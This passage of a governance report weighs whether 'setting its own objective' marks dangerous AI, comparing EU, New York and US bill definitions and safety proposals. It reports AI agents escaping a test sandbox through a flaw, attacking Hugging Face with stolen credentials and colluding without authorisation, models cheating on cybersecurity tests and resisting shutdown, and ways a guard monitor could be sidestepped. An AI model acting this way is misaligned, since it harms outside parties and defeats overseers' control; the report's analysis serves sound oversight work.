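The European Union's AI Act adopted the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in Article 3. *Recital 12* adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies. Such a difference does not necessarily mean that the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with its work.

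The non-binding guidelines address the problem more directly by describing implicit objectives, which are goals that nobody stated but that people can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. These goals may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Under this definition, reaching the end of the level could count as an objective of the CoinRun agent. So a system can fall under the Act whether or not a person wrote the objective it pursues.

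European law instead doesn't count systems as AI if they only carry out rules written by people. This presumably excludes an ordinary thermostat. According to the European Commission, it may also exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a handwritten formula. The OECD, however, counts game-playing systems and planning algorithms as AI. The disagreement matters because a program can find an unwanted subgoal by search alone. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had never learned anything.

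Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties in Europe, and a voluntary code describes how to meet them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities (behavioural tendencies) as possible sources of serious risk. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems. Setting one's own objective isn't among them. The list doesn't define "goal-pursuing", which is awkward because customers pay for agents that pursue goals. But a year before the Hugging Face attack, it included several things that OpenAI's agents later did, such as working together in ways nobody had authorised.

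New York's legislature came closer to drawing the line. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as passed in June 2025, counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Without the condition about harm, the definition would have covered much ordinary behaviour, since an agent takes hundreds of steps that no user requested. The final definition of a critical safety incident, as published by the New York State Senate, omits the clause about user requests. It refers to deaths and injuries, to harm from a catastrophic risk, and to models that deceive their developers to get round controls. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amendment brought the law closer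 to California's and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Five test cases

The table applies the four readings of "sets its own objective" to five cases. Each row concerns the goal the system actually pursued.

| Case | Origin | Selection | Revision | Endorsement | Unintended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | No, a person sets the temperature | No | No | No | No |
| **CoinRun agent** | Yes, but only in that training produced the goal | No | No | No | Yes, the end of the level |
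| **Curiosity-driven agent** | No, its designers wrote the reward | No | No | No | Yes, when it finds a screen of static |
| **Hugging Face agents** | Yes for the break-in, no for capturing the flag | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, the break-in |
| **Human employee** | Partly, since she has ambitions besides her duties | Yes, she took the job | Yes, she can resign | Often | Usually not |

On the selection reading, the line covers the Hugging Face agents and the employee. It excludes the CoinRun agent and the curiosity-driven agent because neither picked a goal from a set of options. It therefore identifies only one of the three systems that pursued something unintended, and only after the fact. The revision reading gives the same results. These five hand-picked cases show that the line wrongly includes some cases and wrongly excludes others, but not how often.

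A goal-setting test would raise a false alarm about the employee, who chooses her goals more freely than any machine in the table. Companies hire millions of people like her, relying on contracts, colleagues, courts and the limits of what one person can do. Some of these protections would be weaker for software, because it can be copied many times overnight. The test would also raise false alarms about some machines. MAGELLAN chose which goals to practise in its text game, and Gaven and colleagues reported no harm.

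The origin reading does best because it covers both the CoinRun agent and the break-in. But people can apply it to the CoinRun agent only if they already know that the agent is heading for the end of the level, not the coin. The reading does well because it nearly restates the question of whether the system learned the wrong goal, and it gives people no new way to find out.

Endorsement seems useless as a legal test. Nobody knows how to establish whether a machine wants to have the goal it has.

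### The best defence of the line

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the line as a rule for designers. On this view, requiring people to set the objective removes one source of danger, and other rules can deal with the rest. A ban on smoking at petrol stations is likewise worth having, although it doesn't prevent every fire.

A practical advantage of such a rule is that an inspector can check, before an agent is switched on, whether its software includes a goal generator or its prompt tells it to find its own projects. Checking which goal a network has learned is far harder. The rule would still be easy to get around, because a user can turn an assistant into an agent with no assigned task by typing one sentence, as Szeider did. But laws often work despite such loopholes, and the makers of large systems keep records that inspectors could ask for.

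The line might also keep responsibility traceable. If a named person has to write down each system's objective, investigators know whom to question when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to keep records, but knowing whom to blame doesn't stop the agents, and responsibility doesn't depend on the line. The OECD says that its definition deliberately leaves liability aside and that humans are ultimately responsible for harm. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* similarly argues that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for what happens next. People can hold OpenAI responsible without pretending that it chose the break-in.

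The strongest argument for this line concerns open-ended mandates. An instruction as broad as the one Schmidt imagined gives a system no reason to stop and testers nothing to compare its behaviour with. A task such as "summarise these ten reports by Friday" provides both an end point and a standard for testing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unlimited damage requires a system that keeps optimising the same objective without limit, so a task with an end removes one of the conditions. But this supports a rule about how broad and how long a task may be, whoever sets it, because a person can write a boundless task as easily as a machine can. A narrow task isn't always enough either. Capturing a flag is a narrow task, but it never ends if the flag can't be captured, and OpenAI's agents kept working on such impossible tasks for days.

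### What other lines would have caught

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several other lines. The table applies them to the three systems that pursued something unintended.

| Line | CoinRun agent | Curiosity-driven agent | Hugging Face agents | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | No | No | Yes | A powerful model that behaves well |
| **Length and breadth of planning** | No | No | Yes | An agent on a long, harmless software project |
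| **Measured tendencies** | Yes, if testers move the coin | Yes, if testers add a screen | Probably | A model that misread its instructions |
| **Acceptance of correction** | No | No | Unclear | A model that asks why before it stops |
| **Graded profile of agency** | As low risk | As low risk | As high risk | A capable agent with the right goal |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | No | No | Doubtful | Minor disobedience by a large model |
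| **AI without goals** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Every useful agent |

A rule can reasonably leave out the two small agents. An agent that runs past a coin harms nobody, so a rule aimed at serious harm should ignore it. The same mistake would matter in a more powerful system.

**Capabilities.** Laws often use computing power as a stand-in for capability because people can measure it before training ends. New York's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A threshold like this would have covered OpenAI's models, but it doesn't measure what a model tends to do. Testing capabilities directly is more informative but also risky. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents broke out.

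In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that governments ban sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They worried that such an agent could see that people might interfere with its reward and would have reason to stop them, an argument that doesn't depend on who chose the agent's goal.

The discount factor $\gamma$ from reinforcement learning shows why length matters. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point now, or spend 50 steps breaking into another system and then earn 20 points. The later reward is worth

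$$20 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.1 \quad\text{if } \gamma = 0.9, \qquad 20 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 12 \quad\text{if } \gamma = 0.99.$$

The short-sighted agent takes the single point, while the far-sighted one breaks in. Developers can't set the foresight of a finished language-model agent this precisely, but they can limit its steps, its budget and the systems it can reach. OpenAI had tried to limit what its agents could reach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the test environment's only route to the internet was a program that fetched software packages, and that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in it.

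A line based on measured tendencies comes closest to the safety claim, because it concerns what a system does with its abilities. The five frontier models that cheated on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests did so at rates of 8% to 14%, which the institute called a lower bound. About half of the cheating runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, involved attacking a system other than the intended target. Anyone who saw those figures before the attack would have had good reason to strengthen the test environment.

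Tests are limited because models may recognise them and testers have to think of the right situation. It also isn't settled what the tests measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* places current cases in a grey area between accidental harm and persistent harmful goals, and considers it unproven that models can develop a stable aim of undermining human control. A regulator could act on the measured behaviour without settling that question.

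**Acceptance of correction.** A system that lets people stop it or change its goal is safer whatever its goal is and wherever the goal came from. This addresses the worry behind the revision reading, because the system's objective can change but people control the change. Testers can check whether a system accepts correction, as Palisade did with its shutdown script. Accepting correction limits the damage from an unintended goal but doesn't prevent one. The CoinRun agent would never resist being switched off, yet it still learned an unintended goal. People also have to notice a problem before they can correct it, which OpenAI was slow to do in July 2026.

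Much writing on governance classifies agents by how they pursue goals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviews 21 scholarly works, describes autonomous goal-pursuit as the ability to complete a complex task independently by learning from the environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces a single dividing line with four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It defines autonomy as acting without outside direction or control. At the lowest level of autonomy, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. The paper models this scale on the six-level one that engineers use for self-driving cars.

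Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car, and argue that different profiles call for different oversight. By their definition, the Hugging Face agents would rank high on autonomy even though people gave them their task, which seems right. But a profile describes how much an agent could do, so an agent with the intended goal could have the same profile as one without it.

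### A duty to be able to shut systems down

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after such an incident. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

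One of those incidents is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is almost exactly what "unintended goal" means in this report, and it applies regardless of who set the objective. The bill also uses the U.S. Code's definition of AI, which refers to human-defined objectives. Its drafters therefore seem to have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a system with a human-defined objective can pursue a goal nobody intended.

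The definition is very broad because it sets no minimum for harm, so an agent that deleted another team's file to free up space might count. But it excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the attack happened outside the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the exemption wasn't a response to it.

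New York's exemption is narrower, covering a model's deception of its developer only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking. Even without the exemption, the law might not have covered the attack, because the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An exemption that ended as soon as a test affected outsiders would handle the Hugging Face case better than either text.

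### AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio would avoid the question of who sets an AI system's goals by building systems that have none. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would keep track of its uncertainty and take no actions in the world.

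People could use such a system to help with research or to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent runs a command, the guard estimates the probability that the command will cause a specified harm, and blocks the command if the estimate is too high. Such a guard would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since using stolen login credentials is a clear case of harm. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a second model that reviews risky actions. The guard would have helped with CoinRun only if someone had thought to specify missing the coin as a harm.

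The threshold needs care when agents take many actions. If the guard allows any command with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and an agent runs 1,000 independent commands just below that limit, the chance of at least one harm is about

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

So the guard would have to judge whole plans as well as single steps.

It is also uncertain whether training would produce a system without goals, since people would still give it the objective of predicting accurately. Butlin's account gives some reason to think it could, because a system whose predictions never affect what it sees next doesn't learn to bring anything about. But a predictor in use affects the world through the people who read its answers. If developers trained it further on the results, it could learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them. Bengio and his colleagues try to prevent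 this by separating the predictor's training from the effects of its answers, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a system as capable as today's leading models.

Keeping the predictor from becoming part of an agent may be harder. A user could ask it which command is most likely to capture a flag, run that command, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this thousands of times a day. The predictor might still have no goal, but the program and predictor together would steer towards the flag. They could also find the same route through somebody else's computers.
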